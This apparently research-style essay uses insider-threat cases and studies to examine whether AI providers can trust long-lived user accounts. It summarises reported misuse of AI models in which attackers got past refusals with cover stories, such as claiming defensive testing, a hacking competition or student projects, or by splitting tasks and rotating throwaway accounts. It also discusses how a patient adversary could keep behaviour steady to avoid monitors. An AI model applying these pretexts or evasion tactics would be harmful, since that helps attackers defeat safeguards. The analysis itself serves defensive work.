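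By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, but investigators initially thought the person probably worked at the CIA. They hoped travel records for the US naval base at Guantánamo would help, but one military command routinely destroyed its records after six months. An AI provider that deletes old conversations could have the same problem reconstructing what a suspicious user did a year ago.

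The FBI arrested Montes on September 21, 2001. It wanted to watch her for longer, but the DIA's director wanted her gone before the bombing of Afghanistan began, because her next assignment would have involved her in it. A court sentenced her to 25 years in prison, and she was released in January 2023. One counterintelligence official told the inspector general, "We only really catch the dumb spies", and attributed her capture to luck.

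### Jia Tan and the wait for XZ Utils

The closest match to a patient adversary with an online account is the person or group who used the name Jia Tan. Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems rely on and that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Tan sent a harmless first patch on October 29, 2021, and then more patches that still look fine in retrospect.

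Tan gained control through pressure on Collin as well as useful work. Between April and June 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens sent Collin emails complaining about delays and urging him to hand the project to somebody else. The pressure continued after Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems. The senders' addresses don't seem to have appeared anywhere else on the internet, so the identities were probably invented to help Tan. This resembles the collusion in online markets, where sellers praised one another, except that these supporters attacked the existing maintainer.

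By December 30, 2022, Tan could add code to the project directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as co-maintainer, no longer needed anyone's approval. Tan published a first release in March 2023 and two days later set Google's automated bug-finding service to send its reports to Tan. That July, Tan turned off one feature during the service's tests, and in January 2024 moved the project's website to a place Tan controlled.

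These changes would have been more useful to a monitor than the code itself, because they gave Tan more control or made it harder for others to notice a problem. But some of them may have been innocent. Honest maintainers make the same sort of changes, so a detector that flagged everyone who asked to receive bug reports would mostly flag people doing legitimate work.

In February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Tan hid a backdoor in a new release. It would have let the attacker run commands on certain Linux machines without logging in. When testing tools started reporting errors, Tan published a misleading explanation and then a quieter correction, while pressing Linux distributors to adopt the new version. Andres Freund, an engineer outside the project, found the backdoor and reported it privately on March 28, 33 days after the release.

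Freund wrote that few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions and most of those had put them only in pre-release software, according to TechTarget. So the attacker spent more than two years gaining trust and got about a month of limited use from it. This was partly luck, since a release that caused fewer errors might have gone undetected for much longer.

Waiting also exposed the plan to events the attacker couldn't control. On February 29, a developer proposed a change to other Linux software that would apparently have defeated the attack. The idea had come up in public in January, and one security researcher speculated that the attacker hurried because of it. If so, a defender can make patience less attractive by changing safeguards often enough that an adversary can't count on an opening lasting a year. An AI provider does this to some extent whenever it replaces a model.

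Nobody in these reports could say who was behind the Jia Tan account. The account lost its access and reputation, but that did not lead police directly to anyone they could arrest.

### Robert Hanssen, who stopped and started

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 and began spying for Soviet military intelligence in November 1979. He was a turned insider in the sense that he began spying after he was hired. But the Justice Department's inspector general concluded in *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) that the insecurities and personality flaws he brought with him probably mattered more than anything that happened at work. He had also been fascinated by spying since childhood. A monitor looking for a grievance or a sudden change in his life might therefore not have found one.

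His spying came in three periods with long breaks between them:

| Period | Why it started or resumed | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1981 | Low self-esteem, fascination with spying, money and a belief that he wouldn't be caught | His wife found him with a message from the Soviets |
| 1985–1991 | Similar motives, plus valuable new information to sell | He cited guilt; the Soviet Union was collapsing and a new hunt for spies had begun |
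| 1999–2001 | Debts, and the excitement of discovering the FBI's search for a spy | The FBI arrested him |

Hanssen gave away the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. He stopped spying twice, for about four and a half years and seven and a half years, although he made one failed approach to the Russians in 1993. Under a rule that judged people only by their last six months, he could have regained trust at many points during these breaks.

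Even with the breaks, his record should not have been clean. In the early 1990s he broke into his colleagues' computers, became nervous, and reported it as a demonstration of a security flaw. His managers believed him. While working at the State Department, he tried to install password-breaking software and said he only wanted to connect a colour printer. He also repeatedly told people secrets they had no reason to know. Neither his personnel file nor his security file mentioned these violations, so his record looked much better than his behaviour had been.

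In August 1990, Hanssen's brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the report, partly because the FBI had no rule about where to send it. The two men later remembered the conversation differently, but the inspector general thought it should have led to some follow-up.

The FBI's computer system kept a log of searches, which was potentially better evidence than anyone's memory. Hanssen searched the system for his own name and address to find out whether he was under investigation. But the FBI reviewed the logs only after an allegation, and nobody had made one against him that it took seriously. Meanwhile, investigators looking for the spy focused on an innocent CIA officer.

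In late 2000 the FBI received information that identified Hanssen as a spy. The bureau gave him a senior job at headquarters to watch him more easily, and arrested him on February 18, 2001, two months before he had to retire. He pleaded guilty, received a life sentence in 2002 and died in prison in 2023. He had escaped detection for more than 20 years, which the inspector general attributed mainly to the FBI's poor internal security rather than to exceptional skill as a spy.

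### Defenders who became attackers

Programmes that give vetted security workers more help from AI models rely on evidence that applicants do defensive work. Two recent cases involved people who could have supplied that evidence.

The first case involves ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2022, DigitalMint, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, hired Angelo Martino, who had worked in cybersecurity since at least 2015. According to court records cited in CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*, he was already engaging in criminal activity when he was hired. DigitalMint says it ran background checks. It isn't clear that he took the job to abuse it, so he doesn't clearly fit either category of insider.

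From April 2023, Martino told members of a gang called BlackCat how much clients of his employer, DigitalMint, could afford to pay. Five clients paid a combined $75.3 million, including nearly $26.8 million from a nonprofit. In the chat that DigitalMint and one client could read, he appeared to be doing his job, arguing that the business was losing money and making what he called a serious offer. In a private channel, he told the gang to keep refusing.

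This is a problem for any monitor that sees only part of what someone does. An AI provider can read every message a user sends it, but it can't see what the user does with the answers or says to other people. A request to draft a firm reply to a ransomware gang would look the same from an honest negotiator and from Martino.

Martino also attacked other companies with two colleagues in the trade, Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg. DigitalMint hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Goldberg worked at another firm, Sygnia, where he managed incident response (helping organisations after a break-in). The three attacked five companies, but only one paid a ransom, of about $1.2 million. BlackCat's administrators were due 20% of it, and the three men split the rest.

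DigitalMint learned of the investigation from the Justice Department in April 2025, two years after Martino began betraying its clients. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty that December, and each received four years in prison in spring 2026. Goldberg had tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Martino received 70 months in prison in July 2026.

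Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Lawfare. By 2016 he was at a company that later became part of Trenchant, which sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. After about six years there, he began selling those tools to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government.

Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* dates the executive's first contact with the broker to April 2022, when he used the name John Taylor. Over three years he signed contracts worth more than $4 million and received at least $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. He used a portable drive to copy the tools from a network with no internet connection, and removed details that could identify him or the company. His administrator access let him see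 all activity and logs on that network.

Trenchant promoted Williams to general manager in October 2024. That month, the company learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. It opened an internal inquiry and had Williams supervise the person running it. The company later fired another employee, and prosecutors say Williams stood by while that man took the blame.

Nobody has identified an event that made Williams start. He told the court about depression, burnout and financial pressure, and his wife said he had begun to change around the start of the COVID pandemic. Prosecutors blamed a taste for luxury, noting that he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* sets out both explanations. If Williams's account is right, closer attention to his welfare might have helped, but if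 the prosecutors are right, his spending may have been almost the only warning sign.

In June 2025 Williams sold another tool, days before an FBI interview that he knew was about the thefts. In the interview, he explained how an insider could have taken the code, and he later admitted taking it that way. He confessed in August when agents confronted him with evidence. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months. He had admitted causing his employer a $35 million loss, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

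The next table shows how long each person appeared trustworthy in the role before the known harm began, and how long the harm lasted.

| Person | Time in the role before known harm | Time from first known harm to exposure | What led to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montes | Little or none | About 16 years | A search for a Cuban agent |
| Jia Tan | 28 months | 33 days | An outside engineer |
| Hanssen | Nearly 4 years | About 21 years | Information given to the FBI |
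| Martino | About a year or less | 2 years | A federal investigation |
| Williams | About 6 years | Over 3 years | An FBI investigation |

Only Jia Tan clearly behaved like a patient adversary. Williams had the longest good record, but there is no evidence that he planned the thefts when he joined. In most of these cases, the larger danger was that the harm went on for years once it started, which a provider that worries only about the waiting period could miss.

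### How rare infiltrators are

Infiltrators seem to be a small minority of known insiders. The figure usually quoted from CPNI's 2013 Insider Data Collection Study is about 6%. Most insiders in that study decided to abuse their access only after joining.

However, this share counts only discovered cases. An infiltrator who prepares from the beginning may be harder to catch than an employee who acts on a grudge. If organisations catch half of their turned insiders but only a tenth of their infiltrators, then 6 infiltrators among 100 known insiders would imply 60 infiltrators and 188 turned insiders in total, a true share of 24%. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If infiltrators were easier to catch, perhaps because background checks expose some of them, the true share would be below 6%.

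The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013) reported that detailed, reliable data were lacking and that the available data did not capture the full scope of the threat. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about insiders, since disclosure can alarm customers.

The known cases are also difficult to classify. Montes was an infiltrator at the DIA, but she had turned while working at the Justice Department. Martino may have been a criminal who happened to get a useful job. Whether someone counts as an infiltrator depends on what they intended on the day they joined, and investigators often have to rely on the person's own account of that.

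The 6% figure is therefore weak evidence about AI users. It suggests that a provider shouldn't design its defences solely around infiltrators. But the share of infiltrators could easily be higher among AI accounts, since opening an account takes minutes, compared with months to get a job at an intelligence agency.

### What AI companies have reported

The best-known misuse reports that AI companies published in 2025 mostly describe attackers who relied on a quick cover story. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The group claimed to work for a legitimate security company running defensive tests, and split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them.

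Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar approach that month. Gemini refused to help a user linked to China with a system the user had already broken into. The user then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got help, and kept using the same excuse. An Iranian group posed as students working on a university project. In these cases the attackers tried to make their requests look legitimate, which takes a sentence or two, and did not need to make their accounts look trustworthy.

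OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who did almost the opposite of building trust. The developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it, which scattered the evidence across accounts. This tactic works well if new accounts get the same answers as old ones, but it would make little sense on a system that gave old accounts much more help.

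In August 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese group that had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. That is longer than the six months in the opening example, but Anthropic presented the nine months as misuse, not as a harmless period before it.

None of these cases shows deliberate trust-building, but the published reports don't rule it out, because they generally omit how old the user accounts were and what their owners had used them for earlier. The reports also rarely give both the date when misuse began and the date when the company noticed it, so the time to detection is usually unknown.

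The companies could be missing patient adversaries for the same reason that organisations miss infiltrators. Investigations start from a request that somebody found suspicious, and a patient adversary may make only one harmful request, worded like a professional's. But it is at least as likely that few attackers have bothered to wait, because a plausible excuse has often been enough and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says that a clean history brings wider access. If providers made excuses less effective and started giving wider access to users with long, clean histories, past cases would be a poor guide to what attackers did next.

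Misuse reports would be much more useful on this question if they gave each banned account's age, the date of its first harmful request and a rough description of its earlier use. A company could publish the timings as ranges, such as "under a week" or "over six months", without helping attackers much.

### How an account differs from an employee

The human cases are only a partial guide to AI misuse, because access to an AI system is usually easier to get. An infiltrator in a company usually has to pass interviews and background checks and then do a real job for years, though the salary partly makes up for the wait. Williams needed a career in intelligence to reach the tools he sold. An ordinary AI account requires little more than an email address and perhaps $20 a month. The difference is smaller for vetted access to AI models, where the applicant may need a genuine passport and job.

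Colleagues can also notice an employee's suspicious behavior. A coworker reported Montes, and Hanssen's subordinates could see that he mishandled secrets. These observations didn't stop either of them, but they included things no computer would have recorded, such as Montes becoming visibly agitated after a phone call. An AI provider has no one watching its users in person. It does have their messages, which can be more complete than a colleague's memory. But the provider has to keep and review them, and the FBI didn't review the logs it had of Hanssen's searches.

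Another difference is that the damage from a harmful AI answer happens on someone else's network or in someone else's laboratory, so the AI provider loses nothing. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* sorts most insider cases into a few types, including theft of sensitive information, sabotage and fraud. Much of this misuse leaves traces on the employer's own systems, and the employer may eventually notice that something is missing, as Trenchant did when its code turned up with a foreign broker.

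An employer normally deals with one person under one name, but the XZ attacker seems to have used several identities, some to contribute code and others to pressure the maintainer. Someone misusing an AI system can also run many accounts at once, and evidence against one is little help in judging the others unless the provider can link them.

Employees who betray their employers also risk prison. Montes received 25 years, and the FBI could follow Goldberg from country to country because it knew who he was. An account holder who uses a false name, especially one living abroad, may face nothing worse than a ban, and asking harmless questions for six months is not a crime anywhere. The risk of prison evidently did not deter Williams, who kept selling tools while the FBI was investigating their theft, and a ban would be a much weaker deterrent for someone in his position.

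## Warning behaviour before insider harm

A precursor is observable behaviour that comes before a harmful act and might warn of it. Coworkers noticed some odd behaviour by Montes and Hanssen, and researchers who studied many more insider cases found warning signs in most of them. If trusted people usually show such signs before causing harm, a provider could offer long-standing users more help and watch for the signs, but only if they appear early enough and are much rarer among harmless people. The published studies are weak on both points.

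### Signs in 83 US defence cases

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people who had taken material from the US Defense Department without permission. The study was for PERSEREC, the department's research centre on personnel security. All 83 had been arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers separately coded each case for 392 variables, using only public information, and a third settled any remaining disagreements.

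The researchers looked for warning signs using the official guidelines for granting security clearances, which contain 75 "disqualifying factors" such as unpaid debts and unreported foreign contacts. They also used threat assessment, a method for preventing violence in schools and workplaces and against public officials. They took ten variables from threat assessment, and 65 of the 83 people (78%) matched at least one.

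| Behaviour or event before arrest | People, out of 83 |
|---|---|
| Someone noticed concerning behaviour or a change | 32 |
| Told someone other than an accomplice or handler about the activity | 21 |
| A problem at work contributed to the decision | 20 |
| Prepared for being caught, for instance by getting a foreign passport | 16 |
| Planned the activity, for instance by inventing a cover story | 15 |
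| Showed a related interest, such as surveillance technology | 12 |
| Sought a particular job in order to take material | 9 |
| A problem in a marriage or relationship contributed | 8 |
| A personal loss, such as a death or bankruptcy, contributed | 4 |
| A problem concerning children, such as losing custody, contributed | 0 |

The people who talked mostly confided in friends or colleagues. In 23 of the 32 cases where someone noticed something, that person reported it.

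All 83 people matched at least one of the official disqualifying factors, but this result is less useful than the 78% figure. The most common factors included breaking rules on protected information (81 people) and breaking a written commitment to the employer (80), and someone who steals secrets usually does both in the process. Jaros and colleagues say it is probably too late to intervene by then, and conclude that threat assessment gives results that are easier to act on.

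The factors that might have shown up earlier were less common. Money was the most common motive, shared by 40 people, but only 21 matched any of the financial factors. The researchers infer that most of those who wanted money were greedy rather than in debt, so a check for debt would have missed them.

Threat assessment has a milder form of the same timing problem. The report counts behaviour up to the day of arrest, which often came long after the first theft. Its summary says most people were active for less than two years, but it lists only 32 of the 79 with known dates, or 41%. Another 11 were active for more than ten years. A friend who heard about the thefts in the fifth year could have helped to end them but would have been too late to prevent the first.

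Apart from seeking a job for the purpose, only the problems and losses that contributed to the decision clearly had to come before the harm. Even if nobody had more than one of those, they would account for 32 people, or 39%. The share who gave a usable warning before doing any harm could therefore be well below 78%.

### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article by Shaw and Sellers in a CIA journal, explains how such signs might fit together. It describes four stages through which a troubled employee can become dangerous.

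The path begins with personal predispositions, such as a disorder that affects judgment, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group. Next come personal, professional or financial stressors, which Shaw and Sellers think particularly affect people with these predispositions. The third stage is concerning behaviour that others can see, such as arguments with coworkers, security violations or unreported foreign travel.

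In the final stage, the organisation handles the problem badly. Managers may never learn of the behaviour, because coworkers don't want to put someone's career at risk or because the police and the employer each know only some of the facts. Managers who do learn of it can overreact. One company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he later said that rude and humiliating treatment by security staff had motivated him.

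The risk grows as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order, but a person can leave the path if something in their life improves or the organisation responds well. Under this model, a warning sign is therefore a chance to help someone as well as a reason to investigate them.

In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they communicated with a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed anything over. Shaw and Sellers also report that, in research on computer misuse, 80% of offenders had already come to their employer's attention, for reasons ranging from lateness to security violations.

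In PERSEREC's public records, by contrast, Jaros and colleagues found disruptive, violent or otherwise inappropriate workplace behaviour in only 7 of their 83 cases, and alcohol problems in 12. Shaw and Sellers cite another study in which 20 of 24 convicted spies had difficulties with alcohol. The samples and definitions differ, but news reports and court papers may also leave out much about how someone drank or behaved at the office. How many warning signs researchers find probably depends a lot on how closely they can examine each case.

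Shaw and Sellers suggest adding up points for each factor to get an insider risk score. This would be almost the reverse of Hu and colleagues' trust score, because it would rise with signs of trouble instead of with harmless messages. An infiltrator who stayed calm and followed the rules would look safe on both. Shaw and Sellers say that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to act, and that the science of determining security risks is "in its infancy". They don't claim that their framework can pick out future offenders.

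### How long trusted people waited

Studies of fraud have better figures on timing. In *Insider Threat Study* (2012), Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues at CERT, a cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University, used US Secret Service case files to examine 67 insiders who had committed fraud, mostly in the financial sector. They could date the main events in 47 of the cases.

On average, more than five years passed between an employee's hiring and the first known fraud. The organisation then took nearly 32 months to detect it, and almost five more months to contact the police. A six-month probation would have ended years before the average fraud began. Some employees had been under personal or financial pressure, but the researchers found no common event, such as a divorce or bankruptcy, immediately before the crimes. Monitoring for one kind of crisis would therefore have missed many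 of the crimes.

An accountant's apparently genuine good work led her employer to give her sole responsibility for two clients' accounts. One client was her supervisor's staffing agency. She added a fake employee to its payroll and took more than $100,000 over six years. Her supervisor discovered the theft while preparing to buy a house, when a large amount of cash turned out to be missing.

Frauds that lasted at least 32 months also cost somewhat more, an average of about $479,000 compared with $383,000 for shorter ones. Their monthly losses were smaller, which may have kept them below the amounts that require a manager's approval. An AI user who spread misuse over a long period could stay below a provider's thresholds in the same way.

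*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers far more cases, with details of 2,402 workplace frauds collected from the people who investigated them. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, much less than the CERT average. This is partly because a few very long cases raise an average more than a median, and perhaps because CERT studied cases serious enough to prosecute.

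Losses rose steadily with the time a fraudster had worked for the organisation:

| Time at the organisation | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |

These figures suggest that a trusted person's fraud costs more. They don't show that long-serving employees are more likely to steal, because ACFE doesn't report how long honest employees had worked. Seniority probably explains part of the increase in losses, since frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. If so, an old AI account would be more dangerous than a new one mainly when the provider gives it more access.

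ACFE also reports that 84% of fraudsters displayed at least one of 20 behavioural red flags. The most common was living beyond one's means, at 39%, followed by financial difficulties, at 29%. But stolen money may have paid for expensive cars and holidays, so living beyond one's means can easily start after the first theft. ACFE describes the red flags as behaviour people often show while committing fraud.

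Other people were the most common source of detection. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's cases, and 55% of those tips came from employees. In the older CERT sample, employees detected 54% of the crimes and customers 30%, while software played a known part in only 6%, though software has improved since then. The ACFE frauds that automated monitoring uncovered had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 months for those uncovered by tips. Monitoring may catch frauds sooner, or it may mostly catch the kinds that are easy to spot early.

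### Why 78% is not a prediction

The 78% figure is the chance that a known insider had shown a warning sign. A security officer or an AI provider needs to know the chance that someone who shows a sign is an insider, which can't be calculated from the 78% figure without information about harmless people.

Jaros and colleagues didn't examine harmless employees, so nobody can calculate how much matching at least one of the ten variables changes the odds that someone is an insider. By Bayes' rule, a match would double those odds if an equally close look at harmless employees in the same jobs found that 39% of them matched. If 78% matched, the same share as among insiders, a match wouldn't change the odds at all. Insiders are so rare that even if a match doubled the odds, almost everyone who matched would be harmless.

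Combining ten variables into one percentage also hides how different they are. Telling a friend that you are stealing secrets is strong evidence, because very few honest people say this. Being turned down for a promotion is weaker evidence, since it happens to many honest people. ACFE's investigators found that 45% of fraudsters had experienced trouble at work, such as a poor evaluation or fear of losing their job, but the figure for their honest colleagues might not be much lower.

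CERT researchers Cummings and colleagues treat the link between a precursor and a crime as a hypothesis until a comparison with harmless cases confirms it. Another CERT study, *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006), found similar patterns of stress and concerning behaviour among spies and people who sabotaged computer systems. Band and colleagues call their models descriptive and ask for better data on how common the risk factors are relative to actual insider activity.

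Hindsight makes ordinary facts look suspicious. Shaw and Sellers, discussing travel as a possible indicator, mention that Montes spent summers with her family in Puerto Rico and a college year in Madrid, but many harmless people have travelled in the same way. PERSEREC's use of two independent coders made the coding more consistent but couldn't remove this bias, because both coders knew everyone in the sample was guilty.

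The samples also contain only people who were caught. If half of all insiders showed signs, and organisations caught 70% of those who did and 20% of those who didn't, 78% of the caught insiders would have shown signs. These figures are invented, but conspicuous people are probably easier to catch, which would make warning signs look more common than they are. Public records could have the opposite effect by omitting signs that coworkers saw, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

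Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation that comes closer to a proper test. Volunteers who worked at the research organisation MITRE looked for similar information, some playing a malicious insider and others a harmless one. The difference in intent led the two groups to behave somewhat differently. But the volunteers were acting, and had no grievance and nothing to lose.

AI companies could run a better test with records they already have. They could match each account banned for misuse with several harmless accounts of the same age and type, remove the banned account's activity from its first harmful request onwards, and have reviewers or a detector try to pick out the banned account. This would avoid hindsight and provide the missing comparison group, but it would leave out users the company never caught.

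### Signs an AI provider could see

None of these studies covered AI accounts, so they apply to AI users only by analogy. An AI provider sees messages, times, devices and payments, but most of the critical path happens elsewhere.

Band and colleagues found that technical actions by many spies and saboteurs could have alerted their organisations to a planned or continuing crime. This is somewhat encouraging, because an AI provider is well placed to record such actions. The table shows which signals seem likely to carry over.

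| Signal | Evidence from insider studies | Can an AI provider see it? | Would an infiltrator show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress or a setback | Work problems contributed in 20 of 83 defence cases | Only if the user mentions it | Probably not |
| Grievance | Revenge was a motive in 13 of 79 defence cases with a known motive | Only if the user mentions it | Perhaps, but they can keep quiet about it |
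| Colleagues' concern | Someone noticed something in 32 of 83 defence cases | Only if someone reports it | Less likely |
| Living beyond one's means | 39% of fraudsters | No | Probably not |
| Probing of limits | Technical warning signs in many cases, but no figure for probing | Yes | Only a careless one |
| Shift of topic | No figure | Yes | Only if the earlier work was unrelated |
| Unusual volume | No figure | Yes | Only if they need many answers |
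| Access outside the stated purpose | 27 of 83 tried to get material they had no need to know | Yes, if the provider knows the purpose | Perhaps not until the harmful request |

An AI provider cannot see most of the warning signs with the strongest evidence, and there is little data on the ones it can see. The exception is seeking access outside the stated purpose, which about a third of the people in the PERSEREC sample had done. The other two-thirds may have taken only what their jobs entitled them to see. An AI provider could use this signal for members of a trusted-access programme, who have described their work, but most ordinary subscribers have never stated a purpose.

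All four visible signals have common innocent causes. A security worker who takes on a new client will change subject, and may send far more requests than usual before a deadline. An honest defender whose legitimate request is refused will probably reword it and try again, which can look like probing. Several signals together would be more informative, for example if a user began to test refusals in a field unrelated to their stated job. This is a reasonable guess, and the matched comparison above could test it.

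Stress and grievances are sometimes visible to an AI provider because some people confide in an assistant. An insider who has turned against an employer might complain about it in one conversation and ask how to get into its systems in another. But most people who complain about their boss do nothing worse, and a provider that reduced access for everyone who sounded angry or depressed would punish people for being open. It seems fairer to give such remarks weight only when the user also mentions a plan or a target, and then only to help interpret a dangerous request.

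Providers could find out some of what a user's colleagues know by making it easy to report the user. Reporting should work best for business accounts, where an employer may learn that somebody has resigned in anger or is under investigation. It would do little about someone who uses a private account at home. Victims are also less likely to report a user than they are in fraud cases, since they may never learn that a model was involved.

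The last stage of the critical path also has a counterpart in AI misuse. Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage incidents in one set of cases, so an abrupt dismissal is risky if it leaves someone angry and still able to access the organisation. A banned AI user loses the account at once but can often open another. A provider that bans someone over a single ambiguous sign also can't see whether their later behaviour would have cleared them.

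### Infiltrators have no change of heart

Most warning signs of insider harm are signs that someone is changing, but an infiltrator intended harm from the start. Whatever grievance or offer of money persuaded them came before they opened the account.

The evidence on precursors therefore comes mainly from insiders who turned after joining. Jaros and colleagues counted 9 infiltrators among their 83 cases, or 11%. That may be too high, because one example in their definition, refusing a promotion to keep access to secrets, could also describe someone who turned later. The report doesn't give separate counts of warning behaviour for the nine, and percentages based on so few people would be unreliable.

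An infiltrator still has to prepare, and preparation can leave traces. They might test which requests the system refuses, or ask about a target long before they need the answer. But someone who knows the provider looks for changes in a user's behaviour can keep theirs consistent. If they eventually want help breaking into a network, they can ask about network security from the first day, so the final request is only a small step from the previous ones. They can also avoid testing what the system refuses, since the provider might record each refusal.

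Background checks done before someone is given access mostly look for past misconduct. According to ASIS's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026), 88% of the fraudsters in ACFE's latest data passed their pre-employment checks without a red flag. Many of them probably had nothing to hide at that point. An infiltrator already intends harm when they are checked, but a criminal record check or a passport scan won't reveal an intention they have never acted on.

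The rightful owner of a stolen account gives no warning because they aren't planning any harm, and the thief's grievances and preparations are in other records. A new device or a sudden change of subject may appear only minutes before the harmful request. A weekly account review would find the change after the thief had the answer.

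## What insider monitoring has caught and missed

The US government used to reinvestigate holders of a Secret clearance every ten years and holders of a Top Secret clearance every five, according to the Department of Defense. A reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 has replaced those reviews with continuous vetting, in which software keeps checking people against official records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs most of the checks, which draw on criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records, according to DCSA (2022).

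### Continuous vetting and what it finds

By June 2026 the government had enrolled between 4.4 and 5 million people, 78% of those it plans to cover, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform. GAO noted in 2025 that the government had already enrolled all national security staff. Most of those not yet enrolled have less sensitive jobs.

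In an edition covering late 2025, the Performance Accountability Council reported about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people each quarter. For 4.5 million people, that would be about 50,000 alerts a quarter. DCSA decides whether each alert is valid and worth pursuing, and staff then gather facts before anyone loses a clearance.

The same edition gives DCSA's estimate that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier than the old system for high-risk posts and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. DCSA (2021) had reported similar figures for contractors, with problems found two years and seven months earlier for Top Secret clearances and seven years and one month earlier for Secret ones.

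Much of this gain comes from checking more often. If problems arise at random points in a five-year cycle and software finds each one immediately, it will find them an average of two and a half years before the next reinvestigation, which is almost exactly DCSA's figure for Top Secret. For a ten-year cycle the average would be five years. DCSA's figure for Secret is higher, perhaps because many of those people were early in their cycle. The figures are good evidence that the government now checks more often, but they don't measure how many dangerous people it finds.

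Continuous vetting has caught some serious cases, two of which DCSA's director described in Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). The system found an arrest warrant for attempted murder against one employee five and a half years before that employee's next reinvestigation. Three days after enrolling another employee, it found that the person was under investigation for ties to a terrorist organisation. But in both cases, another authority already suspected the person and had recorded the suspicion.

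Most of what the checks find is arrests and financial problems. An FBI service alerts agencies when new criminal records appear for their staff. DCSA had enrolled about 602,000 people in it by 2024 and had received 2,232 alerts that year, 1,258 of them for arrests, according to ClearanceJobs (2024). For part of fiscal year 2021, ClearanceJobs counted 19,000 alerts about 14,000 contractors, mostly concerning crime or finances. About 8,000 of those contractors had not reported the problem themselves, although the rules required it. Continuous vetting evidently helps find problems that people have hidden from their employer when those problems appear in court or bank records.

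Concealed intent leaves no such record. Ana Montes's objections to US policy would not have appeared in a credit file, and even the insiders in Jaros and colleagues' study who wanted money often had no debt. Most people in debt are no danger to anyone. A DCSA official quoted in Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for non-sensitive federal workforce* gave the example of unexpected medical bills and said the agency wanted to work with people on such problems.

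The alerts also create work. Cases in which an alert needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. ExecutiveGov reported that unresolved alerts have kept some contractors' employees from moving to new jobs. An AI provider that held up a user's access during each inquiry would similarly delay honest specialists.

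### Measuring whether it works

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended in 2017 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence develop performance measures for the new checks. The office agreed but postponed the work until it had finished rolling out the checks, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2021). By March 2021, agencies had enrolled about three-quarters of eligible national security staff in the checks, but there were still no such measures. In December 2022, Congress ordered the office to produce them, and in November 2023 the office issued guidance that included measures of quality.

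The data remained poor. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that seven agencies should have supplied for one quarter of 2024 and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. Thirteen of the 305 concerned continuous vetting, and 12 of those had problems. Some measured how long an agency took to settle an alert, and others how long it took to remove a person's access when an alert pointed to an imminent threat. DCSA couldn't supply the removal times because its computer systems don't record them. The office had still not fixed the reliability problems by July 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

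A company monitoring its own users would most want to know how long it takes to remove someone's access after a warning, since a trusted person can keep doing harm until then. But even accurate figures on speed wouldn't show how many insiders the checks had missed, because nobody can count them until something else exposes them.

### Planting insiders in a real company's records

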